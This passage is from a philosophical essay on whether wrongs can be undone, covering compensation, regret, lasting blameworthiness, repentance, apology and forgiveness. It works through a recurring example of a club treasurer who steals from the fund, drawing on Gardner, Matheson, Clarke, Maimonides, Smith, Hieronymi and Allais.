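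The reply doesn't fully support her argument. For small wrongs, such as an unkind remark, a spoken apology is often enough, particularly when the victim has no reason to doubt the wrongdoer's sincerity. When an apology is too easy to make, the trouble is presumably that the victim has no evidence that the wrongdoer means it, and a payment is only one way to provide that evidence. The treasurer could also provide some by confessing before anyone suspected her, or by giving up her post.

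Hayenhjelm has also changed the claim she set out to defend. The strong claim was about full compensation, but on her account the Bullingdon Club could pay in full without righting any wrong, and the child could right one with some shells. Full compensation then matters mainly as a sign that the wrongdoer is trying. A treasurer who could repay the 1,000 but offered the members a touching gesture instead would not convince anyone that he was trying. Still, if the weak claim means that a payment can never do more than cover a loss, her examples are good evidence that it is too weak.

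A payment that the agent arranged before the act cannot express regret for it, because she was still planning the act at the time. Hayenhjelm draws this conclusion about people who impose risks on others and promise in advance to pay for any injuries. If a treasurer set the money aside before the theft and later regretted stealing, she would need to show her regret in some other way, because the members would have received the 1,050 anyway.

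### The duty to do the next best thing

Even if paying never righted a wrong completely, wrongdoers would still have to do it. W. D. Ross included reparation in his list of basic duties in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He called them prima facie duties, meaning that each one settles what a person ought to do unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. The duty of reparation arises from one's own earlier wrongful act, much as the duty to keep a promise arises from having made it. It is therefore separate from the general duty to do good. A hospice might make better use of 1,000 than the club would, but the treasurer has a reason to give the money to the club that doesn't apply to the hospice. Ross also thought that someone who rightly breaks a promise in order to relieve another person's distress ought to make it up somehow to the person he made it to, though he has nothing to be ashamed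 of.

Ross took these duties to be self-evident and did not try to derive them from anything else. Gardner (2011), in *What is Tort Law For?*, proposes what he calls the continuity thesis to explain the duty to repair. He begins with Neil MacCormick's example of a father who promises to take his children to the beach today, but spends the day helping one of his students who gets into serious trouble. It seems that the father now ought to take the children tomorrow, although he never promised to go then.

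Gardner rejects the idea that this is the original duty, which the father has yet to perform. That was a duty to go today, and once today is over he has either performed it or not. But there were reasons behind the duty, such as sparing the children disappointment, and people can act on a reason more or less fully. A trip to the beach tomorrow would spare them much of the disappointment, and if it rains all week, a trip to the ice rink would spare them some. The continuity thesis is that the reasons which made the original act a duty still apply after the breach, and normally make it a duty to do the next best thing. In the same way, a person's reasons for making good a loss he wrongfully caused are the reasons he had for not causing it.

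The treasurer had several reasons to leave the fund alone. One was that the club needed the money for its bills, and repayment with interest meets that need almost completely. Another was that the members had the right to decide what happened to the money. She can respect that right from now on, but for some weeks she made the decision for them, and no payment can undo that.

The next best act always leaves some of the original reasons at least partly unsatisfied, or it would be as good as the original. Gardner calls what is left over the remainder, and it is why a breach remains a breach however well the agent repairs it. No later act can even partly satisfy one of these reasons, which is that the agent had a duty. A breach followed by the best possible repair therefore falls short of doing one's duty in the first place. Gardner uses this against the view, made popular by Oliver Wendell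 Holmes, that breaking a contract and paying damages is as good as keeping it. He also denies that courts could close the gap by adding to the damages. If the treasurer paid the club 2,000, it would have more money for its bills, but the members would have had no more say over the fund during the weeks when she had it.

Repair sometimes prevents an act from being wrong. If a bank pays a stranger's salary into a woman's account by mistake, she does wrong only if she keeps it. Goodin writes of what would *otherwise* count as wrongful, which suggests that injuries in general work like this. Gardner thinks that is a mistake. With most torts (civil wrongs such as trespass and defamation), even prompt repair leaves enough undone to make the act wrong.

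The fact that the past is fixed does not settle whether the wrong in taking something could consist in failing to make it good. For the woman with the stranger's salary, the wrong is failing to return the money, so if she returns it, she has never done anything forbidden. The treasurer has done something forbidden even if she repays the 1,000, because the members already had a complaint on the day she took it. Since the distinction depends on how much the repair leaves undone, some cases will be hard to classify. Using a neighbour's ladder for ten minutes without asking may be one of them.

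*Wrongs, Remedies, and the Persistence of Reasons* (2023) defends the continuity thesis against critics who object to the role it gives to wrongdoing in justifying the duty to repair. One form of the objection is that if the treasurer must repay because the club needs its money, her brother seems to have the same reason to pay, so it is unclear why the duty should fall on her. A defender can reply that the duty to look after the fund was hers from the start, and that whatever made it hers still applies.

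Jules Coleman thought that a victim could have a claim to compensation without the wrongdoer having a duty to pay it. He argued that corrective justice requires someone to make good a wrongful loss, but does not settle who must pay when the wrongdoer has gained nothing, as when a careless driver hits a pedestrian. Gaus objects that someone has to provide the money, and that taking it from innocent people creates new injustices. He also thinks that the pedestrian's complaint is against the driver, not society at large. If he is right, a public fund could cover all her losses without resolving that complaint.

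### Losses that no payment can make up

Gaus agrees with Lomasky that some losses can't be fully compensated, such as an athlete's paralysis after a car accident. The athlete who would take 100,000 dollars for a bad month would take no sum for this, because he has no other goal for which he would accept being paralysed. By Nozick's definition, then, no amount is full compensation. That doesn't mean a driver who caused the accident owes nothing, or that the amount doesn't matter. On the continuity thesis, the driver had reasons to protect the athlete's income and independence as well as his body. Money for a suitable house and training in a new profession serves those reasons, so a million dollars is much better than a thousand, even though both fall short.

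Death is a harder case, because the victim cannot receive anything. Suppose a drunk driver kills a man who leaves a wife and two small children. Nozick's definition depends on how well off the victim is with the payment, so it cannot be applied to someone who no longer exists. The driver can still pay the family, and much of that payment will be ordinary compensation for things like the man's lost earnings, but they receive it for their own loss. If the man had left no relatives, the driver would have wronged him just as badly but would have nobody to pay.

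The driver may still owe part of the payment to the dead man. One reason not to kill him was that he was bringing up two children, and if the driver pays for their schooling, he serves that reason to a small extent. (Philosophers disagree about whether the dead can have claims, but the children certainly can.) The most important reason was that the man had his own life to live, and the payment repairs none of that loss.

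What a payment for a death expresses matters a great deal. If the driver opens by asking the widow how much she wants, he is treating her husband as something he broke and can pay for. On Hayenhjelm's account, he would have to make clear that he had no right to put the man's life at risk, and the widow and the neighbours could understand this even though the man cannot. Hayenhjelm doesn't think that righting a wrong requires repairing the harm, so the man's death is not in itself an obstacle. But she has in mind compensation that a wrongdoer gives to the victim, who is dead here, so at best the driver can right the wrong he did to the family.

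After atrocities and long-standing injustices, survivors may care less about the amount paid than about who admits what. Margaret Urban Walker argues in *Moral Vulnerability and the Task of Reparations* (2014) that the fundamental issue in such cases is whether victims have the standing to call those responsible to account. By that measure, the confidential settlement with the families of the Claudy victims lacked the most important part, an admission of liability.

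Hayenhjelm discusses wrongs such as forced sterilisation, which officials carried out when society did not recognise the right they were violating. The victims never had that recognition, so there is no better earlier state to restore. Compensation has to aim at how things ought to have been, and might include teaching about the victims in school history lessons. She suggests, without arguing for it at length, that no payment can fully right such a wrong until society has publicly acknowledged the right. A government that paid the women it had sterilised while still sterilising others would be acting like the Bullingdon Club, whose members paid for the damage they did to restaurants and then did it again.

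## What regret and a change of character can alter

The club's members will probably think better of the treasurer's repayment of 1,050 if she is sorry for the theft. But she could be sorry without repaying anything, or without changing, like someone who apologises every time he loses his temper. She could also change without being very sorry, if she grew out of stealing as other people grow out of driving too fast. Anyone judging her therefore has to consider separately what regret and a change of character can alter.

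### Regret, agent-regret and remorse

People can regret almost anything. Sussman, in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, gives the examples of a hot summer and the impossibility of squaring the circle. Remorse is narrower and involves a commitment as well as a feeling. Any member of a club can conclude that the treasurer ought to repay the club's money, but that is a belief about someone else. If the treasurer feels remorse, she accepts the obligation and starts to act on it.

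Bernard Williams argued in his essay "Moral Luck" that there is something between the two, which he called agent-regret. He imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child. The driver was sober and attentive, his lorry was in good repair, and the child ran out too suddenly for him to stop. A passer-by would be horrified, but the driver will feel something more, because he killed the child. He will want to apologise to the parents or do something for them himself, and a payment from an insurance fund would not satisfy him. His friends will rightly tell him that it was not his fault, but they would be disturbed if he had already worked this out and felt no worse than the passer-by.

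It is strange that the driver should come close to blaming himself when nobody else should blame him, since they may all believe the same things about the accident. Daniel Jacobson, quoted in *Is Blameworthiness Forever?* (Khoury and Matheson, 2018), offers one explanation. In real life, a driver cannot just stipulate that he is blameless, and a decent person would keep wondering if he could have braked sooner. On this account, his self-reproach is admirable but mistaken. Sussman thinks instead that agent-regret is a rational attitude in its own right. We can judge the driver without deciding between them, because on either account he did nothing forbidden.

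Some philosophers do infer wrongdoing from distress in cases where every option is terrible. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a Nazi guard makes Sophie choose which of her two children will live, and both will die if she refuses. It seems right for her to choose and to feel dreadful afterwards. These philosophers argue that if the feeling is appropriate, she must have done something wrong. Lane (2025), in *Why Unavoidable Moral Wrongdoing Is Impossible*, offers another explanation, based on what Susan Wolf calls the "nameless virtue", roughly a readiness to take responsibility for more of what one has done than one is at fault for. Sophie and the lorry driver would both have this virtue, and their distress would be appropriate even though neither did wrong.

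A judge who treated distress as proof of guilt would convict the most conscientious people. Treating calm as proof of innocence would be just as bad. A treasurer who feels nothing has taken the same 1,000 as one who is distressed, and she may feel nothing because she has never cared what the members think.

### Does blameworthiness last?

Unlike the driver, the treasurer deserved blame on the day of the act. Philosophers disagree about whether she can deserve less blame thirty years later.

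Khoury and Matheson do agree that it will always be true that she deserved blame on that day. They call this trivial, because it follows from the fact that the past is fixed and doesn't show how much blame she deserves today. A woman who was a fast swimmer at twenty will always have been one at twenty, but she may be slow at seventy. They reject the claim that someone who deserves a certain amount of blame for an act when she does it deserves exactly that amount at every later time, as long as she is the same person.

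Their objection is that being the same person requires very little. On a biological theory of personal identity, being the same living organism is enough. The psychological theory that Derek Parfit developed relies on direct connections, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or continuing to hold a belief. Two stages of a life are strongly connected if they have at least half as many of these connections as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. But identity requires only an unbroken chain of strongly connected stages. Such a chain links a woman of seventy to herself at two, though she remembers nothing from that age and wants none of the same things.

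Khoury and Matheson imagine a ruthless conquistador called Leon, who drinks from a well that lets people live for centuries. At thirty he massacres the inhabitants of the island where he found the well. His personality changes no faster than anyone else's, but by the age of 530 nothing distinctive is left of it. He now has the mind of a moral saint, with no memory of the massacre and none of the beliefs or desires that led to it. He is still the same person on both theories, so if blameworthiness lasts as long as the person does, he is as blameworthy as ever. Khoury and Matheson find this very hard to believe. They think that to blame someone is to attribute a flaw to him, and Leon no longer has any.

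On their own account, the blame someone still deserves depends on how many of the relevant psychological traits remain. It can stay constant for decades, fade slowly, or drop suddenly after a moral awakening. Good works cannot reduce it directly, though they may be evidence that the person has changed. Leon may still owe compensation to the victims' descendants, for example if he profited from the massacre.

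Parfit (1984) had already made a similar claim about punishment in *Reasons and Persons*. He imagines a man of ninety, one of the few people who deserved the Nobel Peace Prize, who confesses that at twenty he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl. Parfit thinks the man may no longer deserve to be punished, because he has so little psychological connection to the young man in the brawl. The crime is still just as much his, but he may deserve less punishment for it, in the way that some accomplices deserve less than others even though all of them are accomplices.

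Part of our leniency towards the old man may come from the prize. A fairer test would be a man of ninety who has changed just as much but spent his life running a grocery. Most people would probably see little point in punishing him either, but they might say the same about a grocer who had hardly changed, because the brawl was seventy years ago. Leon's case avoids these problems, but it is so far from ordinary life that we can't easily tell how much to trust our reactions to it.

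Matheson (2024), in *Blameworthiness Is Terminable*, describes a young woman who commits a theft and later apologises, compensates the victim, and reforms so thoroughly that stealing is no longer an option for her. The victim forgives her. Matheson argues that she now deserves at least slightly less blame, which is enough to refute the claim that blameworthiness can never diminish. He compares blame to fear of a bear, which stops making sense once the bear has lost everything that made it dangerous. He doesn't mean that the thief is exculpated, since that would imply she was never to blame. His argument covers only minor wrongs, and he leaves open whether someone could become less blameworthy for an atrocity.

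In *Is Blameworthiness Terminable?* (2025), Randolph Clarke argues that blameworthiness never ends. He points out that nobody can truthfully say, "I was guilty of that theft, but I am no longer guilty of it." If guilt for a theft never ends, and anyone guilty of a theft is blameworthy for it, then blameworthiness for it never ends either. Clarke accepts that people can stop being admirable, but he thinks this is because we usually admire a person overall. We blame people for particular acts, and their later conduct doesn't change those acts.

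The sentence about guilt sounds false, but "guilty of that theft" may mean only that she committed it and had no excuse, which will always be true. It doesn't obviously follow that anyone should hold it against her today, and Matheson disputes that step. He asks what form the blame could take. She has paid what she owed and people can trust her again, so neither a demand for payment nor distrust would be fitting. If someone told her that she had done wrong but had since put it right and become a better person, she would probably find it comforting.

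Clarke replies by imagining someone who knows all this but has never talked to her about the theft. He intends to tell her exactly what he thinks of it, and to tell other interested people who haven't heard. Until then, he won't carry on as if it never happened. Clarke thinks this person still holds the theft against her and need not be making a mistake. This is plausible if he is a member of the club who trusted her, but much less so if he is a stranger who hears the story thirty years later and tells her neighbours. Clarke needs only the possibility of someone whose blame would be fitting. But then her lasting blameworthiness may mean little, because she could remain blameworthy even if nobody who actually knows her could fittingly blame her.

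Clarke also argues from forgiveness, which presupposes that someone is to blame. If repentance ended blame, it would leave nothing to forgive, yet repentance is one of the best reasons for forgiving. Khoury's *Forgiveness, Repentance, and Diachronic Blameworthiness* rejects the assumption that blameworthy people remain blameworthy however much they repent. Matheson, citing Khoury, suggests that forgiving may be more like acknowledging that someone is no longer to blame. Clarke replies that a person who stops blaming for that reason has merely corrected an error. This reply seems right, and it is a problem for the view that repentance can remove *all* the blame before the victim forgives, but not for the more modest claim that it can remove some.

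Fazeli (2026), in *The Boundaries of Blameworthiness*, agrees with Matheson that blameworthiness can end but disagrees about why. If blame requires a present flaw, then a tyrant who dies unrepentant stops being blameworthy at his death, because the dead have no character traits. Matheson answers that we blame the dead as they were when they were alive. Fazeli proposes that being blameworthy means deserving a certain amount of harm, and that blameworthiness shrinks as the person suffers that harm. In his example, a friend borrows a fountain pen during a seminar and decides to keep it. When the owner confronts him in front of everyone, the friend suffers and feels guilty, and he then deserves no further blame.

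This explains well why blame for small wrongs seems to end. But it also seems to imply that if the members humiliated the treasurer enough, she would stop being blameworthy even if she were already planning the next theft. Remorse would help only because it is painful, which is hard to believe.

### Reforming, forgetting and taking a pill

Suppose Rita, Fred and Petra were treasurers of three different clubs, and each stole 1,000 twenty years ago. Rita gradually came to see what her theft had meant to the members, and worked for years to become someone who would not steal again. Fred has forgotten his theft and would happily steal again tomorrow. Petra took a pill the morning after her theft that removed her greed and made her care about other people's property.

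Khoury and Matheson would say that Rita deserves less blame now than she once did. However, they have to be careful about which traits count. If every psychological connection mattered equally, she could become slightly less blameworthy by changing her taste in music, which has nothing to do with the theft. Khoury avoided this problem in earlier work by suggesting that the relevant traits are the ones that produced the act. On Clarke's view, Rita is exactly as blameworthy as she was twenty years ago, though there may be good reasons not to tell her so.

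Both sides can agree about Fred, who has forgotten his theft but still has the greed that led to it. Khoury and Matheson can therefore still find a flaw in him. John Locke thought that people deserve no punishment for crimes they have forgotten, a view that the philosopher Peter Geach called "morally repugnant". Parfit also thinks that memory loss is not enough and that changes of character are more relevant. Fred feels no remorse, but only because he does not remember the theft. Matheson notes that wrongdoers often have a duty to remember what they did, so if Fred let himself forget, he may be at fault for that too.

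Petra's case is the most difficult. If blame depends only on the traits that survive, she became less blameworthy overnight. To the worry that their account makes it too easy to escape blame, Khoury and Matheson reply that people cannot change their beliefs and desires at will, but the pill makes this easy. Parfit says that most arguments about desert would require us to know the nature and cause of a change of character, and in Petra's case the cause makes a large difference. If she took the pill because she was horrified at herself, she had begun to reform before she swallowed it, like an alcoholic who takes medication to help him stop drinking. If her husband dissolved it in her coffee, she was just lucky (and retraining a software agent may be more like this). If she bought it before the theft, planning to use it to escape blame afterwards, it is very hard to believe that the plan could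 work.

Clarke can explain why it fails, since he thinks no later change makes any difference, but he has to say the same about Rita. A better explanation is that losing the traits behind an act is not enough, and that it also matters whether the agent changed *because* she saw that the act was wrong. Rita changed for that reason. Petra may still do something similar, because she now cares about other people's property and will presumably be appalled when she remembers Monday. Whatever she then does about the theft will be her own response, even if the pill made it possible.

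### Can repentance turn sins into merits?

Religious writers have made stronger claims for repentance. The Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and discussion, records two sayings on the subject by Reish Lakish, a third-century rabbi who had spent some years as a bandit, according to the online library Sefaria. One is that repentance makes deliberate sins count as unwitting ones, and the other is that it makes them count as merits. The Talmud reconciles the two by the motive for repenting. In the translation in Sefaria's *Yoma 86b*, if someone repents out of love, "his sins become like merits", but if he repents out of fear, they count only as unwitting. Steinsaltz (2014) explains that this means fear of punishment.

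Taken literally, this would mean that a sufficiently loving treasurer could turn her theft into a good deed. The Maharsha, a commentator quoted in Israel National News' *Praying to G-d*, reads it more cautiously. Someone who repents out of love does more good than he must to make up for the sin, and the merits come from these extra deeds. The treasurer's theft is still a theft, but it has led her to do good deeds she would not otherwise have done. According to another religious text, which Israel National News prints in translation, God will pardon a person who repents properly but without this love, but the sins do not become the equivalent of virtues.

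Even on the cautious reading, the saying is about how God counts a sin. It doesn't imply that the treasurer took the money by accident, or that she may keep it, since Jewish law separately requires thieves to return what they stole. Nor can people rely on the saying to sin first and repent later, because the Mishnah, the older code on which the Talmud comments, denies the opportunity to repent to anyone who says, "I will sin and repent."

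In "Repentance and Rebirth", an essay in *On the Eternal in Man* (1921), the German philosopher Max Scheler accepted that nobody can change what happened. But he thought that an event in someone's life gets its full meaning only from the whole life, so its meaning isn't settled while she is still alive. When she repents, in his view, she rejects both the act and the attitude it came from, and the act loses its power over what she does next.

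A theft can turn out to be the event that made someone honest. This may matter a great deal to the treasurer, who might otherwise conclude that she is a thief and may as well go on stealing. It matters less to the club, whose members would have good reason to be annoyed if she told them that stealing from them was the best thing that had ever happened to her, even if it was true. Scheler's claim is most convincing as a claim about what the theft means for her and what she does next, neither of which changes the fact that she wronged the members.

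### Meeting the same opportunity again

Moses Maimonides gives a criterion for complete repentance in his twelfth-century code of Jewish law (Laws of Repentance 2:1). The sinner has the opportunity and the ability to commit the same sin again, and refrains because he has repented, not because he is afraid or too weak. Maimonides' example is a man who once slept with a woman forbidden to him. Later he is alone with her in the same country, still in love with her and still physically strong, and he does not sleep with her again.

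The treasurer's equivalent would be to have charge of the fund again when she is short of money and nobody is checking the accounts. If she leaves it alone, the members learn more than they could from any declaration that she has changed. A treasurer who had not changed would say the same, because saying so is easy and might get her the job back. Evidence of a changed disposition has to be much more likely if she has changed than if she hasn't.

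We can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose a judge starts out thinking the treasurer is as likely to have changed as not. For each row, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that she has changed as the first percentage divided by the sum of the first two.

| What the judge learns | Chance of this if she has changed | Chance of this if she has not | New probability that she has changed |
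|---|---|---|---|
| She declares that she has changed | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| She leaves the fund alone while an auditor watches | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| She leaves the fund alone when she could take money unnoticed | 95% | 30% | 76% |

Each of Maimonides' conditions rules out some other explanation of why the person refrained. If an auditor is watching, fear is enough to explain it, and if the treasurer has just inherited a fortune, she may not need the money. Refraining once is still not conclusive, because dishonest people don't steal every time they can. Somebody also has to trust her with the fund before anyone can find out whether she has changed, and the members may reasonably not want to risk their money.

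Maimonides thinks that incomplete repentance also counts. The text in Sefaria's *How do we make Teshuvah?* says that someone who repents in old age, when he can no longer repeat his misdeeds, is still a penitent, "although it is not the best repentance". It also says that God forgives even a man who repents on the day he dies. This makes sense if God can see into people's hearts, but a human judge has only their behaviour to go on. A treasurer who repents on her deathbed may be sincere, but the members will never be able to see whether she would have acted differently.

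Maimonides' criterion also differs from Khoury and Matheson's account, on which blame fades as the desires behind an act disappear. Maimonides is looking for someone who still has the desire and no longer acts on it, like the man in his example, who still loves the woman. Petra might never meet his conditions, because the pill has removed the temptation, but Rita might meet them every week if she still notices how easy it would be to take the money. It would be odd to think less of Rita's reform because she is still tempted. She needed to lose her willingness to take what belonged to the members, and she can lose it while still wanting more money.

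### What regret can help to undo

Regret cannot undo the theft in the first two of the five senses of "undo". The theft still happened, and if it had stopped being wrong, the treasurer would have nothing to feel remorse about. Regret also doesn't repay the club's 1,000, though it may lead her to repay it. The members may also feel that she owes them some sign that she is sorry.

Regret more plausibly affects blame. If Matheson is right, a treasurer who changes because she recognises that she did wrong deserves less blame, but one who weeps after every theft and then steals again does not. If Clarke is right, the reformed treasurer deserves as much blame as ever, though most people may have no good reason to keep blaming her. Whether she is an ethical agent is a separate question, since even Clarke accepts that our overall assessment of a person can change as the person does. Under the present-character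 rule, her remorse is some evidence in her favour, and twenty years of not stealing from the fund is much stronger evidence.

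## What apology and forgiveness can settle, and who can settle it

The treasurer could feel remorse without telling anyone, but an apology has to reach the people she stole from, and only they seem able to forgive her. So what she can settle depends partly on them, and they may be dead, unreasonable or too forgiving.

### What an apology has to contain

To work out when a payment can count as an apology, Hayenhjelm borrows a list of five elements from the philosopher Kathleen Gill. The person apologising

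1. acknowledges that the incident happened,
2. acknowledges that it was inappropriate in some way,
3. acknowledges responsibility for it,
4. expresses regret and remorse, and
5. expresses an intention not to do such things again.

Suppose the treasurer tells the members, "I took 1,000 from the fund in March. It wasn't mine to take, and nobody else had anything to do with it. I'm ashamed of it and I won't do it again." That covers the whole list. If she says instead that she is sorry there has been a problem with the fund, she acknowledges only that something happened. If she says she only borrowed the money because her husband was ill, she admits taking it, but the members may wonder whether she thinks she did anything wrong.

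*Just Apologies* (Smith, 2013) describes a much more demanding ideal, the categorical apology, which has twelve parts. The offender and the victim agree on a detailed record of what happened. The offender accepts blame, and does so herself instead of leaving it to a lawyer or a chatbot. She names each harm separately, so that she doesn't apologise for careless bookkeeping when she stole. She also names the moral principles she broke and commits to them. She addresses the victim directly, as someone entitled to argue with her about right and wrong. She wishes she had acted differently, feels appropriate guilt and sympathy, and isn't apologising purely for her own benefit. She provides redress and never repeats the offence.

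Hayenhjelm thinks this asks too much of apologies in general. A visitor who insults his host by showing the soles of his feet can apologise sincerely without adopting the host's view of feet. This seems right, though Smith doesn't claim that lesser apologies are worthless.

Suppose the treasurer sincerely apologises in June and steals again in November. Her apology was complete by Gill's list, but Smith's requirement never to reoffend means it was never categorical, though nobody could have known that in June. It is more natural to say that she apologised and then broke her word. But Smith has a good reason for including future conduct, since it is one of the things victims most want to know about. He complains that researchers who study apologies tend to leave it out.

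He also complains that lawyers and legislators confuse apologies with expressions of sympathy. Anyone at a funeral can say "I am sorry your daughter died", but only the person responsible can say "I deserve blame for killing your daughter." Many American states have laws that stop courts from treating certain apologies as evidence of liability. Some cover only sympathy, while others also cover admissions of fault.

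Some victims want an admission of wrongdoing more than money. Smith describes a woman whose employers fired her days after she told them she was pregnant. She had a strong legal case and could have used the money, but she wanted them to admit that they had wronged her and promise not to do it again. She never sued, because she thought a court would turn her complaint into a claim for money.

### What makes an apology convincing

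*Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?* (Ohtsubo and Watanabe, 2009) tested the idea that victims find an apology more convincing than words alone when the offender spends money or goes to some trouble to make it, because someone who didn't care about the relationship wouldn't bother. People in the experiments did judge such apologies to be more sincere, and a later study by Ohtsubo, Watanabe and colleagues (2012) found the same pattern in seven countries.

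The cost of amends shows how much the offender wants forgiveness, but she may want it for bad reasons. Suppose the treasurer spends 500 on amends beyond what she owes. If she is about to move away and the members' trust is worth little to her, she would have little reason to spend so much on pretending to be sorry. But if their trust would give her access to another 5,000, she could profit from spending the 500 even if she felt no remorse.

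The wording of an apology matters too. The legal scholar Jennifer Robbennolt asked people whether they would accept an offer to settle a legal claim. Depending on the version they received, the other party offered no apology, expressed only sympathy, or accepted responsibility. Smith reports the results:

| | Would accept | Would reject | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No apology | 52% | 43% | 5% |
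| Sympathy only | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Apology accepting responsibility | 73% | 13–14% | 13–14% |

Sympathy alone made people less likely to accept than no apology did, mostly because it left them unsure. An admission of fault raised acceptance by 21 percentage points. Smith objects that even in Robbennolt's example of a full apology, the speaker admits to going too fast and not looking but doesn't offer to pay or promise to be more careful, so the apology would still count as full if he did the same thing the next day.

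Apologies can also work well when they cost almost nothing. In a study by Johannes Abeler and colleagues (2009), 45% of dissatisfied customers withdrew their complaints after receiving an electronic apology, compared with 23% of those offered cash to do so. Smith thinks the customers should have found the apologies obviously insincere. But the cash may have looked like a bribe, and a customer's complaint is a much smaller matter than a theft.

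Smith also cites nineteen medical malpractice cases, in which 91% of those with an apology settled, compared with 38% of those without. These percentages presumably represent only ten of eleven cases and three of eight. The defendants who apologised may also have made better offers.

These studies measure how people respond to apologies, which can't establish whether an apology repaired the wrong, because a victim can believe a liar, and a treasurer who is sorry may apologize so awkwardly that nobody believes her.

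### Forgiving, justifying, excusing and condoning

Victims can stop being angry without forgiving anyone. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness*, a stranger in a crowded market deliberately treads on your foot. You are angry until you realise he was quietly warning you about a pickpocket. His act was justified, so you have nothing to forgive. There is likewise nothing to forgive when a treasurer pays a builder out of the fund because the clubhouse roof is collapsing.

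When we excuse someone, we accept that the act was wrong but deny that she was to blame. If a new medicine had left the treasurer so confused that she thought the fund was her own bank account, the members could excuse her. On the usual view, they can forgive her only if they still think she did wrong and had no good excuse. That is why it can be insulting when someone says they forgive you for something you had every right to do.

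Condoning is harder to separate from forgiving, because people use "condone" in two ways. A member who says that every treasurer takes money now and then condones the theft by treating it as acceptable, so he can't also forgive it. Another member may think the theft was disgraceful but tell the treasurer to forget about it because he hates confrontation. He condones it in the sense that he doesn't resist it strongly enough, and he may well have forgiven her too.

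In The New Inquiry's interview *we don't all mean the same thing by 'blame'*, the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi says that people who forgive must still believe that the wrong was serious, that they deserved better, and that they can expect better of the wrongdoer. Suppose a member stops being angry because he decides that the treasurer is just the sort of person who steals. He no longer expects better of her, so he has dismissed her or come to hold her in contempt, which is easy to mistake for forgiveness because it can be very calm.

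### Kolnai's paradox

Aurel Kolnai argued in "Forgiveness" (1973–4) that it is hard to see how forgiving could make sense. If the treasurer has not repented, the wrong still stands, and the members seem to condone it by forgiving her. If she has repented completely, she has already rejected what they objected to, and they seem to have nothing left to forgive.

If repentance removes only some of her blame, as Matheson thinks, the members still have something to forgive. But we still need a reason for them to stop resenting her for it. Their anger was a reasonable response to what they believed about the theft, and according to Hieronymi they must keep believing it.

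Hieronymi (2001), in *Articulating an uncompromising forgiveness*, answers that resentment is a protest against the threatening message of a wrong, in this case that it is acceptable to treat the members this way. When the treasurer apologises, she withdraws that message. The members then no longer have a reason to protest, although everything they believe about the theft is still true.

This fits the treasurer's speech at the meeting very well. It works less well if she never apologises but the police, the members and the local newspaper all condemn the theft so firmly that nobody could think it acceptable. The threat is gone, yet the members may not have forgiven her and would probably still want an apology. Some victims also forgive people who never apologise. Luke Russell, another philosopher, thinks we can forgive a wrong regardless of what we believe about its message.

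Kolnai could also reply that if an apology removes the point of being angry, the victim has nothing left to decide. Hieronymi seems willing to accept something like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists her among the philosophers who think a victim is obliged to forgive someone who has repented, apologised and made up for the wrong.

Lucy Allais's answer, in "Wiping the Slate Clean" (2008), separates the wrongdoer from the act. The members can go on judging that the theft was wrong and that the treasurer had no excuse, but stop letting the theft determine how they feel about her as a person. Allais thinks blameworthiness justifies blame but doesn't require it, so they can let go of their anger without changing their minds about the theft. They can therefore forgive a treasurer who has not repented without implying that she did nothing wrong. If she has repented, forgiveness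 still gives her something more, but she has no right to demand it.

A member can easily separate the woman from her theft if it was out of character. But if she has stolen from three clubs and is planning to rob a fourth, the thefts show fairly accurately what she is like, and a member who feels about her as though they didn't may be ignoring the evidence. Allais can reply that the member may forgive her and still think she is a bad person whom the club should keep away from its money. That is coherent, but the member would then treat her exactly as a sensible person who hadn't forgiven her would.

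Hieronymi better explains why an apology matters, and Allais better explains why the victim can still choose whether to forgive. The two accounts are compatible if an apology gives the members a good reason to forgive but doesn't oblige them to.

### Guilt, trust and debt

Philosophers also disagree about what amends achieve when they succeed. In *Responsibility and Atonement* (1989), Richard Swinburne compares a wrongdoer's guilt to a debt. The wrongdoer does her part to remove it through repentance, apology, reparation and penance, and the victim completes the process by forgiving her. Penance goes beyond making up for the loss. If the treasurer repaid the 1,050 and then spent her Saturdays repainting the clubhouse, the painting would be penance. Not every wrong requires all of this, and the victim has some say in how much is required.

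Guilt in Swinburne's sense has to concern where she stands with the members rather than the fact that she stole, since nothing removes that fact.

Linda Radzik argues in *Making Amends* (2009) that the aim of making amends is reconciliation. The theft gave the members good reason not to trust the treasurer, so she has to become trustworthy and give them good reason to believe that she has. In an earlier article that Hayenhjelm quotes, Radzik describes a son who quarrels with his mother and then spends his weekend cleaning her garage, presumably not to compensate her for any damage to it. For Radzik, the work matters as a sign that he takes his error seriously, whereas Swinburne would count it as something extra towards his debt.

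Other philosophers compare saying "I forgive you" to cancelling a debt. According to Dana Nelkin, the victim releases the wrongdoer from having to keep apologising and making amends. Brandon Warmke adds that the victim takes on an obligation to stop blaming the wrongdoer. If a member forgives the treasurer on Monday but shouts at her about the theft on Friday, he has now wronged her.

Russell objects that people can forgive a wrongdoer who has already apologised and made up for everything, when there is no debt left to cancel. Feelings are also a problem for this account. A creditor who signs away a debt has cancelled it, however he feels afterwards. But victims sometimes say "I forgive you", mean it, and find that they are as angry as before. Many of them would say that they had tried to forgive and failed.

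Settling the debt doesn't always restore trust, since the members might write off the 1,000 out of pity while the treasurer is still lying to them. Swinburne's account combines the two, which works when both happen, but a judge needs to know whether the treasurer has settled the debt, restored trust, or both. The debt account bears on what she owes, but Radzik's is more useful for judging her as an agent, because whether she is trustworthy now is a large part of whether she is ethical now.

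### When the victim is dead, refuses or forgives too easily

Many philosophers think that only the victim can forgive, just as only a creditor can cancel a debt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if a friend announced she had forgiven the Spanish Inquisitors for torturing heretics, we would wonder whether she understood how forgiveness works. Others think that people closely connected to the victim can forgive as well.

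The treasurer wronged a whole club. Its members can vote to write off the money, because it belongs to the club, but a vote can't make the member who recommended her for the job stop resenting her. Charles Griswold thinks a group can't forgive, because it can't feel resentment as a group. Others think an organised group can forgive by deciding to withhold further blame. Even if they are right, a member who voted against the decision can still feel that the treasurer betrayed him personally.

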